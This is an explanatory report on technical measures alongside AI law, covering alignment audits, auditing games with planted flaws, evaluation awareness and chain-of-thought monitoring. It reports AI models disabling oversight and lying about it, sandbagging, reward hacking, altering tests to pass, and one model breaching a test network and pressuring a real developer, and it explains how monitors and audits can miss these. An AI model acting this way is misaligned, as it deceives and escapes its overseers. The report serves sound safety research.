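# Technical measures alongside AI law: audits, monitoring and access controls

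## What technical measures are and why the law might need them

Governments try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through law, which places duties on the people who build, sell and use AI systems and penalises breaches. A technical measure is a practice or tool that examines, watches or restricts an AI system directly, such as a test for hidden aims before release, a program that reads an AI agent's logs as it works, or a setting that keeps the agent off the open internet. Some writers call these measures "technical policy". Companies run most of them, mostly by choice, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

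Supporters argue that technical measures can supplement AI law, mainly by detecting misalignment early and by shaping how companies release their systems and to whom.

### Misalignment

Misalignment is a system's tendency to pursue ends, or use means, that its developer or user did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, also includes conflict with society's intentions in its definition. In one experiment it describes, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

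Such behaviour can arise unintentionally because developers cannot write down everything they want. They train a model on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, which captures only part of their real aim of making a product that helps people accurately. Further safety training narrows the gap but may not work everywhere. For example, a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language that was rare in the training data. Developers also cannot simply inspect a model for such problems, because what it has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numerical parameters, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

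Misalignment differs from error, as when a chatbot invents a court case, and from misuse, as when a model writes malware at a criminal's request, though these can be hard to tell apart in practice. It also matters whose intentions count. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) separates the normative problem of deciding how AI systems should act from the technical problem of getting them to act that way. A system can do what its developer wants and still harm other people. A search for unintended behaviour will not flag that system, so deciding what developers may intend remains a job for law.

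### How law acts, and three limits on it

AI law sets duties in advance, which can be to register a model, test it, disclose facts about it or report serious incidents. Afterwards, it imposes penalties or orders compensation. People comply with the duties in large part because they could be penalised if they don't.

One limit of law is that it changes more slowly than AI. The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, was proposed in 2021 and received final approval in May 2024, and ChatGPT came out in between. Rules can also rely on a measure that becomes outdated. Some apply only when the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold, but developers have since found that they can improve results by using more computing power when the model answers,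 which is not included in the training total.

Passing laws faster would not entirely solve this problem. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who want to prevent harm must write rules before anyone can fully understand the effects of the technology or of the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a similar idea the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

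Law also depends on information that developers hold, such as what data they used, what safety problems came up in development and how a model did on internal tests. Much of this never becomes public. Leading companies also have models in internal deployment, meaning that their own staff use them, often before release, and these can be more capable than any model outsiders can examine. Some of the secrecy protects trade secrets and security, and some can hide questionable practices. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so by private contract, and they can influence the timing, the scope and whether the results are published.

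Even full disclosure helps regulators only if they can interpret it. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), cites the grounding of the Boeing 737 as an example. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the risks of the flight software later implicated in the crashes, and the software avoided closer scrutiny because it was labelled low-risk. The paper also cites US graduation figures, now rather old, showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% went to the private sector.

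The remaining limit is a lack of tools to check compliance. Reuel, Soder and their co-authors compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could actually do at the time, and found duties that nobody knew how to verify:

- European rules called for training data with attention to possible bias, but researchers had no accepted framework for deciding what counts as fair.
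- American and European rules required developers to report very large training projects, but regulators had no method of verifying whether a company was training a large model.
- Chinese rules told providers to keep their systems oriented towards "mainstream values", but users could get round the training meant to instil such values.
- All three jurisdictions asked for evaluations of risk, and for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed.

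Toolmakers have since filled some of these gaps. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes COMPL-AI, an open-source suite that translates the EU's AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks. It also describes AI Verify, a national toolkit that combines automated tests with checks on a company's processes. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) goes further and proposes acceptance tests that a company's software would run before every deployment, leaving a record indexed to the articles of the law.

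*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 publicly available checkers and found them useful for a first orientation but unreliable as proof of compliance. The checkers simplified the law, hedged their conclusions and risked giving developers false confidence. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects arguments that compliance may be difficult or even impossible to measure while experts lack agreed benchmarks for basic concepts such as bias and interpretability (how far people can understand why a model produced an output). Companies can now run tests for many of their legal duties, but it is much less clear what passing those tests proves.

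### What the measures do

Technical measures fall into three groups: those that produce evidence, those that impose restrictions, and those that bring knowledge from other disciplines into building and testing AI.

Audits and monitoring produce evidence. An alignment audit is a structured search for unintended aims or behaviour in a model. An auditor might place a model in a simulated office, give it a task that the office's oversight software obstructs, and record whether the model switches the software off and how it then explains its actions. The developer's own staff can run such an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for a broader process in which outsiders with secure access to confidential material verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices as a whole. Some of these outsiders are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and can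 see some of the same material as its staff.

How much an audit proves depends on that access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's own claims. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out deception by the company about important matters only at level 4.

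Monitoring is continuous or sampled checking of what a system does while it is in use and, where possible, of its reasoning. Many recent models produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before an answer or action. In one evaluation, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that high scores might lead developers to remove those capabilities. The chain of thought in one run included both the possibility that the task was a test of alignment and the option of deliberate sabotage "to get deployed". Someone who read only the answers would have had much less evidence of either. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving. The o3 example also shows evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves.

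Restrictions apply whether or not anyone has found a fault in the system. An access control limits who may use a model or what the model may reach. For example, a company might confine a coding agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so that a mistake cannot spread to live systems. Release decisions can also impose restrictions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before releasing them because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A restricted release goes further by offering a model only to approved users or for approved purposes. A developer could, for instance, limit a model that excels at finding software flaws to vetted security teams.

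Access restrictions work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. Keeping a model from the public does not remove every danger, because the model can still cause harm when the developer uses it internally.

Knowledge from other disciplines becomes a technical measure when it shapes a test, a training target or a design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions related to suicide. All three refused the most dangerous requests for instructions and answered the harmless factual questions, but they differed over the cases in between. Clinicians, unlike programmers, have special skill in judging how risky such a question is and what a good reply would be.

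### What counts as early

Early detection means finding misalignment before it causes serious harm. This can happen during training, during use inside the company, or soon after release, but the developer has fewer options at each later stage. During training, the developer can change the data or the objective, or abandon the model, and the consequences fall mostly on the developer. A model used internally is not yet public, but it may already be writing code or handling company files, so it may do some damage before the problem is found. After release, a developer can add a filter to a hosted model or withdraw it, but can do little more than issue a warning about an open-weight model.

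*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of assessment as catching problematic behaviour before harm follows, but testing before release can miss some faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports on a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Ordinary testing would have missed this, because their scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

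Audit findings also go out of date because developers constantly change models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that technology can serve some of the functions of law is older than today's AI. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) argued that law, norms, the market and "architecture" all constrain what people do. Architecture is the world as people find it, including what others have built, and online it consists largely of code. In the magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argued that code already regulates life on the internet because it determines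 how easy it is to stay private or to censor speech. People choose how to write that code, and if government steps back, private interests make the choice. Lessig asked whether the public would have any part in it.

Lessig (2003) argues in *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law* that the protection a person has is the sum of what law and technology provide. The early web did not identify its users. In 1995 the browser company Netscape introduced cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, and privacy fell although no law had changed. Technology can also override a balance that the law has struck. For example, an e-book reader can block the copying of a short passage that copyright law lets anyone copy. In 1998 the US Congress backed such restrictions by banning their circumvention.

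The comparison with AI holds better for some measures than for others. A disabled print button in an e-book reader enforces itself, because the user cannot print. Access controls, when they work, enforce limits in a similar way. A model's trained habits are different because no engineer wrote them line by line, and users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Audits and monitoring only produce evidence, which someone then has to act on.

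Leech and colleagues relay a scheme in which AI governance consists of layers on top of the technology, starting with a technical layer for understanding the systems. Reuel, Soder and their co-authors call for research on the tools that policy aims require but that are not yet available, and for more technical staff in government. They add that when regulators know more about what companies do, the threat of detection becomes more credible and compliance improves.

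*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can identify where government needs to step in, help policymakers choose between policies, and improve the options by making rules easier to enforce or obey. The paper organises the field by capacities, meaning what a government, company or outside researcher must be able to do. Five of these capacities directly concern technical measures.

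| Capacity | What it allows people to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate a system's abilities, risks and effects | Find the blind spots in a safety test |
| Access | Study a system and its data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Let outside researchers examine a model |
| Verification | Check claims about a system | Confirm what data a developer trained on |
| Security | Protect a system from theft, tampering or unauthorised use | Prevent the theft of a model |
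| Operationalization | Turn laws and principles into concrete procedures | Translate a legal duty into a technical requirement |

A sixth capacity, ecosystem monitoring, concerns the development of AI as a whole. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues exclude work that directly aims to make systems safer, such as developing a better training method, and class it as AI safety research. In practice the two categories overlap, since an alignment audit may help a developer repair its model and also help a regulator decide whether to trust it.

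### The argument in five premises

The following argument combines points from the literature on technical governance and from Lessig, but no one author sets it out in this form.

1. Law lacks timely information about AI systems and direct means of acting on them.
2. Technical measures can supply the information and the means.
3. These measures detect misalignment reliably, and early enough to matter.
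4. What they find changes what companies build or release.
5. They strengthen law and do not displace it.

If all five premises hold, technical measures are a real supplement to AI law. Premise 1, which restates the limits on law, is well supported. Premise 2 is only that the measures *can* help, and existing tools support it at least in part. The cases that follow test premises 3 to 5, any of which could be false even if the first two are true.

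Two kinds of mistake could undermine Premise 3. A measure can miss misalignment, or it can raise so many false alarms that people stop listening. Misses are more worrying because a clean result may persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. In some experiments, models scored lower on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A common response is to layer several safeguards so that each might catch what the others miss. This helps only if the safeguards fail in different ways, and a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next.

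Premise 4 is about people's incentives. An audit finding changes nothing until someone with authority over the model acts on it, and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model. A company that delays a launch for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks from more capable models, including when they would restrict access. The frameworks differ in their thresholds and in what happens when one is crossed, and there is still little evidence of how well such practices work. It therefore matters a good deal who could compel a company to make a change if it refused.

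Premise 5 depends on the difference between a complement and a substitute. A technical measure complements law if it makes law work better, and substitutes for law if it takes law's place. The same audit could do either. If a regulator receives the findings and has the power to act on them, the audit complements the law. If legislators drop a bill because companies already audit themselves, the audit has become a substitute, and a company can later abandon a voluntary audit without breaking any rule.

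Most writers on these tools entirely reject using them in place of law. Both groups led by Reuel warn against techno-solutionism, which means relying on technical fixes for problems that also involve conflicts of value. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) holds that technical tools can support legal and ethical governance but cannot replace it. Kolt and colleagues want developers to design AI systems that follow legal rules, but insist that this is no substitute for regulating the developers. These writers are describing what should happen, and legislators and companies may act differently.

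In Lessig's history of spam, many people resisted laws against unsolicited email because they saw them as censorship. Private filters spread instead, and they let through plenty of spam while blocking a great deal of legitimate mail. Lessig concluded that weak public rules increase the demand for private ones, which can restrict people more than the law would have. On that view, companies that decide alone who may use a powerful model are also regulating, and the people they turn away may have nowhere to appeal.

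Law can strengthen technical measures in return. Brundage and colleagues ask for legal protection for good-faith safety research, and for a body with government-approved standards and the power to discipline careless auditors. An auditor with such backing would depend less on the goodwill of the company it audits.

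## Testing alignment audits on models with planted flaws

Premise 3 was that technical measures detect misalignment reliably, and early enough to matter. This is hard to check for alignment audits because nobody knows beforehand which flaws a model has. If auditors examine a new model and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed something. Even if they find one flaw, nobody knows how many others remain.

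Researchers test auditing methods through auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden aim or habit and to deny having it. Then they give the model to people or AI agents who do not know about this planted flaw and ask them to identify it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often the auditors find or miss it and compare different methods on the same model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

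Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The hidden objective was reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training in ways its developers would reject. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results without solving the problem.

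*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers also trained the model to hide its objective when people tried to draw it out. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it.

So people can sometimes discover an aim that a model has learned to hide. But a test with one model, one flaw and four teams is too small to show how often audits succeed. Researchers also cannot repeat such a game with the same people, who by then know the answer. Some of the same researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model repeatedly without remembering the answer.

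### How auditors search a model

The simplest method is behavioural probing, in which an auditor sends the model a prompt, reads the answer, changes one detail and tries again. For example, an auditor could test whether a model flatters people from a particular company by submitting the same weak essay under several affiliations and comparing the feedback.

Some probes change the form of the conversation:

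- In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is", and the model continues from there.
- In user persona sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may still give it away when it writes as somebody else.
- In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format altogether and has the model continue a piece of raw text.

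These are black-box methods, because the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out.

Auditors can also search the training data for anything that might have taught or rewarded bad behaviour, then test whether the model learned it. This requires the developer's cooperation and a lot of reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments. The company had learned that its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed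 one of the four. Even the larger search depended on knowing what kind of trace to look for, which an auditor looking for an unknown aim does not know.

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder separates these into features that people can often recognise, such as one that becomes active when the text is about government regulation. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the activations in words. Auditors can also change the activations with a steering vector. They measure how activations differ between honest and dishonest answers, add that difference while the model is answering, and compare the result with the normal answer. These are all white-box methods, meaning they require access to the model's internals, which outsiders get only if the developer agrees.

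Auditors may need access to a model's internals to find some flaws. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

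Finally, auditors can have other models do the probing. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that does this, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" that outlines a scenario, such as an office assistant that finds evidence of fraud. Over many turns, an auditor model plays the user and invents the files and software responses that the target model sees. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other traits. People can then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

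Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran every instruction once on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judge models scored each transcript. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, so the company no longer controls the tool that others may use to check its models (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

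### Success rates on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare these methods across many flaws. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others are much narrower, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

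The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 sample conversations, 3,000 of which showed the behaviour. They trained the rest on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI system had behaved that way, and these models then played the part of that system.

At this stage many models confessed their planted flaws when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated system to elicit confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half the models they also penalised the original confessions, which made those models better at hiding their flaws.

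The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if a separate model judged any of them right. The agent made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools.

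| What the agent could use | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the tool, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the agent often neglected the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

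Some tools made agents worse at finding flaws. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time on these false admissions. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted flaw. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and do not cover every kind of flaw. On models that withhold information when users might harm animals, agents found the flaw in 37 of 64 runs with Petri and in 60 with chat alone. Petri did help with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong. Agents found that flaw in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and in 17 with chat alone.

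Interpretability tools gave mixed results. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs when it used chat alone. This rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed the agent towards regulation as a topic, and to 14 with activation oracles. But two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. The agent could also fail to interpret a good clue. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

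How the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger version. On the latter models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and most lowered it.

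These figures give little reason for confidence in an audit that finds nothing. Even with the best tool, the agent failed in 42% of runs, although it had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. A stronger investigator would probably do better, and the researchers think further work on the tools would help. The target was also an old model by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at hiding things.

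### From planted flaws to real ones

A planted flaw is probably easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small part of the model, and that researchers can often detect this change in the model's activations. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more diffuse. A model audited in practice may also have several flaws, or none. AuditBench contains no models without a planted flaw, so its success rates do not measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none.

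In January 2026 Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a test of its own audit on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. Catching an open saboteur is a useful minimum standard, but a model that sabotaged work only occasionally, and in ways that resembled honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher speaking personally, similarly said in May 2026 that auditors can usually find hidden goals that people have designed into a model, at least when the model is aware of them, but that auditors may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

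Auditors do find flaws that nobody planted. In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

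AISI then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to study the behaviour safely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who only asked questions would therefore have missed the problem. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

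This investigation produced a detailed account of a real flaw, but it took place after the model had acted against people outside the test. It is good evidence that audits can explain misalignment, but weaker evidence that they catch it early.

### How many trials are enough

Misaligned behaviour can also be so rare that auditors never see it. Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it stays hidden in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it stays hidden in all of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore:

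1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, auditors who run 1,000 trials have about a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1,000). To have a 95% chance, they need (1 − *p*)^*n* to fall to 0.05, where *p* is the probability of the behaviour in each trial and *n* is the number of trials. That takes about 3/*p* trials, or 30,000 in this case.

The table gives the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once. The first column of results uses the number of transcripts per model in the Petri 2.0 tests.

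| How often the behaviour occurs | 362 trials | 1,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.4% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 9.5% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 25.9% |

The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 trials, the auditors can be 95% confident only that it occurs less than about 3 times in 1,000. A behaviour that rare could still do a lot of harm. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about 1,000 times a day.

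Real audits differ from this model in several ways. The judge may miss the behaviour. If it misses half the cases, the auditors need about 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. Trials based on the same scenario are also not really independent, because a scenario that lacks the right trigger will fail to elicit the behaviour however often the auditors run it.

However, auditors design scenarios to provoke bad behaviour rather than sampling at random, so behaviour that is very rare in ordinary use can be common in an audit. This is the main reason a few hundred transcripts can be useful. But it also means that the rate in the audit no longer indicates the rate in ordinary use. For this reason, Anthropic advises caution about frequency estimates from one of its own searches. It adds that a model may look better than another only because the auditors have not found the scenario that would make it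 behave badly.

### Models that recognise the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in an audit as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption, which makes it the main objection to alignment audits. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind will only produce more misleading evidence.

Test awareness has grown quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, evaluators saw signs of it in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Fortune (2025) reported. The company still judged the model safe but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment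 evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

The 96% figure should be read with care, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may behave no differently, whatever it concludes. Anthropic tried to isolate the cases where test awareness affected behavior by having an investigator with interpretability tools look for links between that awareness and the model's choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse,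 or by how much. Without those estimates, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but a model that cheats less when told it is being tested would make an audit too reassuring.

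OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions.

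The two findings are compatible, since the line in the Fable experiment also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than the mere suspicion of being tested. They also mean that auditors cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model has a habit that would otherwise appear in 1 in 10,000 trials, but suppresses it completely whenever it considers that it might be in a test, which happens in 96% of trials. The habit would then appear in only 4 of every million audit trials, and auditors would need about 750,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The AISI result does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, only that a model that did would have many opportunities to suppress the habit.

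### Models that adapt to the person asking

A model can also detect who is testing it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in August 2026 with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, includes the logged-in user's email address in the text the model receives. The researchers ran the tool under 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary members of the public. They gave Claude models four tasks unrelated to the user's identity: predicting their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating their chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a borderline request.

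The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident about solving hard problems, and it graded slightly more harshly. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. People who work on AI safety made up only 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

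The models rarely revealed any of this in their written reasoning. A judge model found explicit mentions of being tested in 1.5% of trials and of the user's identity in 0.84%. In a further comparison of Askell with ordinary users, 22 of 24 models from six families were less confident with Askell, 16 of them to a statistically significant degree. The older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, at rates of up to 64%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time.

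Zhong and colleagues did not find that these shifts were harmful in themselves. But many audits use made-up names and companies, so they would miss behaviour that depends on the presence of a real, important person. Safety researchers who test under their own names may also see behaviour that other people do not.

### What auditors do about it

The most direct way to make models less likely to recognize a test is to make the test more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios with more concrete detail and added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor model and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Together, the changes reduced voiced evaluation awareness (the model saying that it may be in a test) by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. A drop of that size would take a model from voicing it in 40% of transcripts to about 21%.

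Realism has limits, though, because some scenarios are inherently suspicious. A test of whether a model will abuse power, for example, has to give it power. More realistic scenarios also hid the temptation among ordinary details, and some models never noticed it, so fewer incidents did not always mean better behaviour. The figures count a model as aware of being tested only if it says so, and the Transluce results show that behaviour can shift even when it doesn't.

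Interpretability offers a way around that last problem. Researchers can find the pattern of activations associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Suppressing the pattern may also make the model less competent, so they compare the result with the effect of a random change. In a forum discussion begun by Igor Ivanov, one participant argued that careful controls can separate the two effects. Another replied that a company may not bother, and that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment tests with the awareness suppressed. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

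Auditors can also take their scenarios from real failures, although this means a failure has to happen first. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. The company found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, evidence that most audits lack.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that, when models recognise a test, auditors should still treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning includes the belief that nothing is real. Mythos 5 often held that belief on invalid grounds, and in the original incident the people were real. The rule prevents developers from explaining away bad results, but it doesn't make good results more trustworthy. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the good results from newer models in this case, and XenoSpectrum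 describes the dispute as being over whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains them.

No audit before release can rule out a hidden flaw, so some writers want developers to rely more on later checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic put through a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but it wants developers to depend more on staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

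## Reading a model's reasoning as an early warning

An alignment audit examines a model for a limited time, but the model may keep working for months afterwards. Monitoring covers that longer period. It can also reveal misalignment before any harm occurs, because many models write out what they are about to do.

### How a monitor works

In a typical set-up, one AI model checks the work of another. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing program. The agent writes reasoning, runs a command, reads the result and writes more reasoning. A second model, the monitor, receives this record along with a description of the task and the agent's permissions, and scores how suspicious each step looks.

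If the score passes a threshold, software can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the record for closer review. Otherwise, the agent carries on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement and argues for more investment in it. About 40 researchers from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and the UK's AISI wrote the paper.

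A model's reasoning can help explain an ambiguous action. An agent that edits a test its program keeps failing may be correcting a faulty test or cheating. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to "fudge" a test, then altered the test to make its code pass. A monitor that saw only the edit would have had to guess why the model made it.

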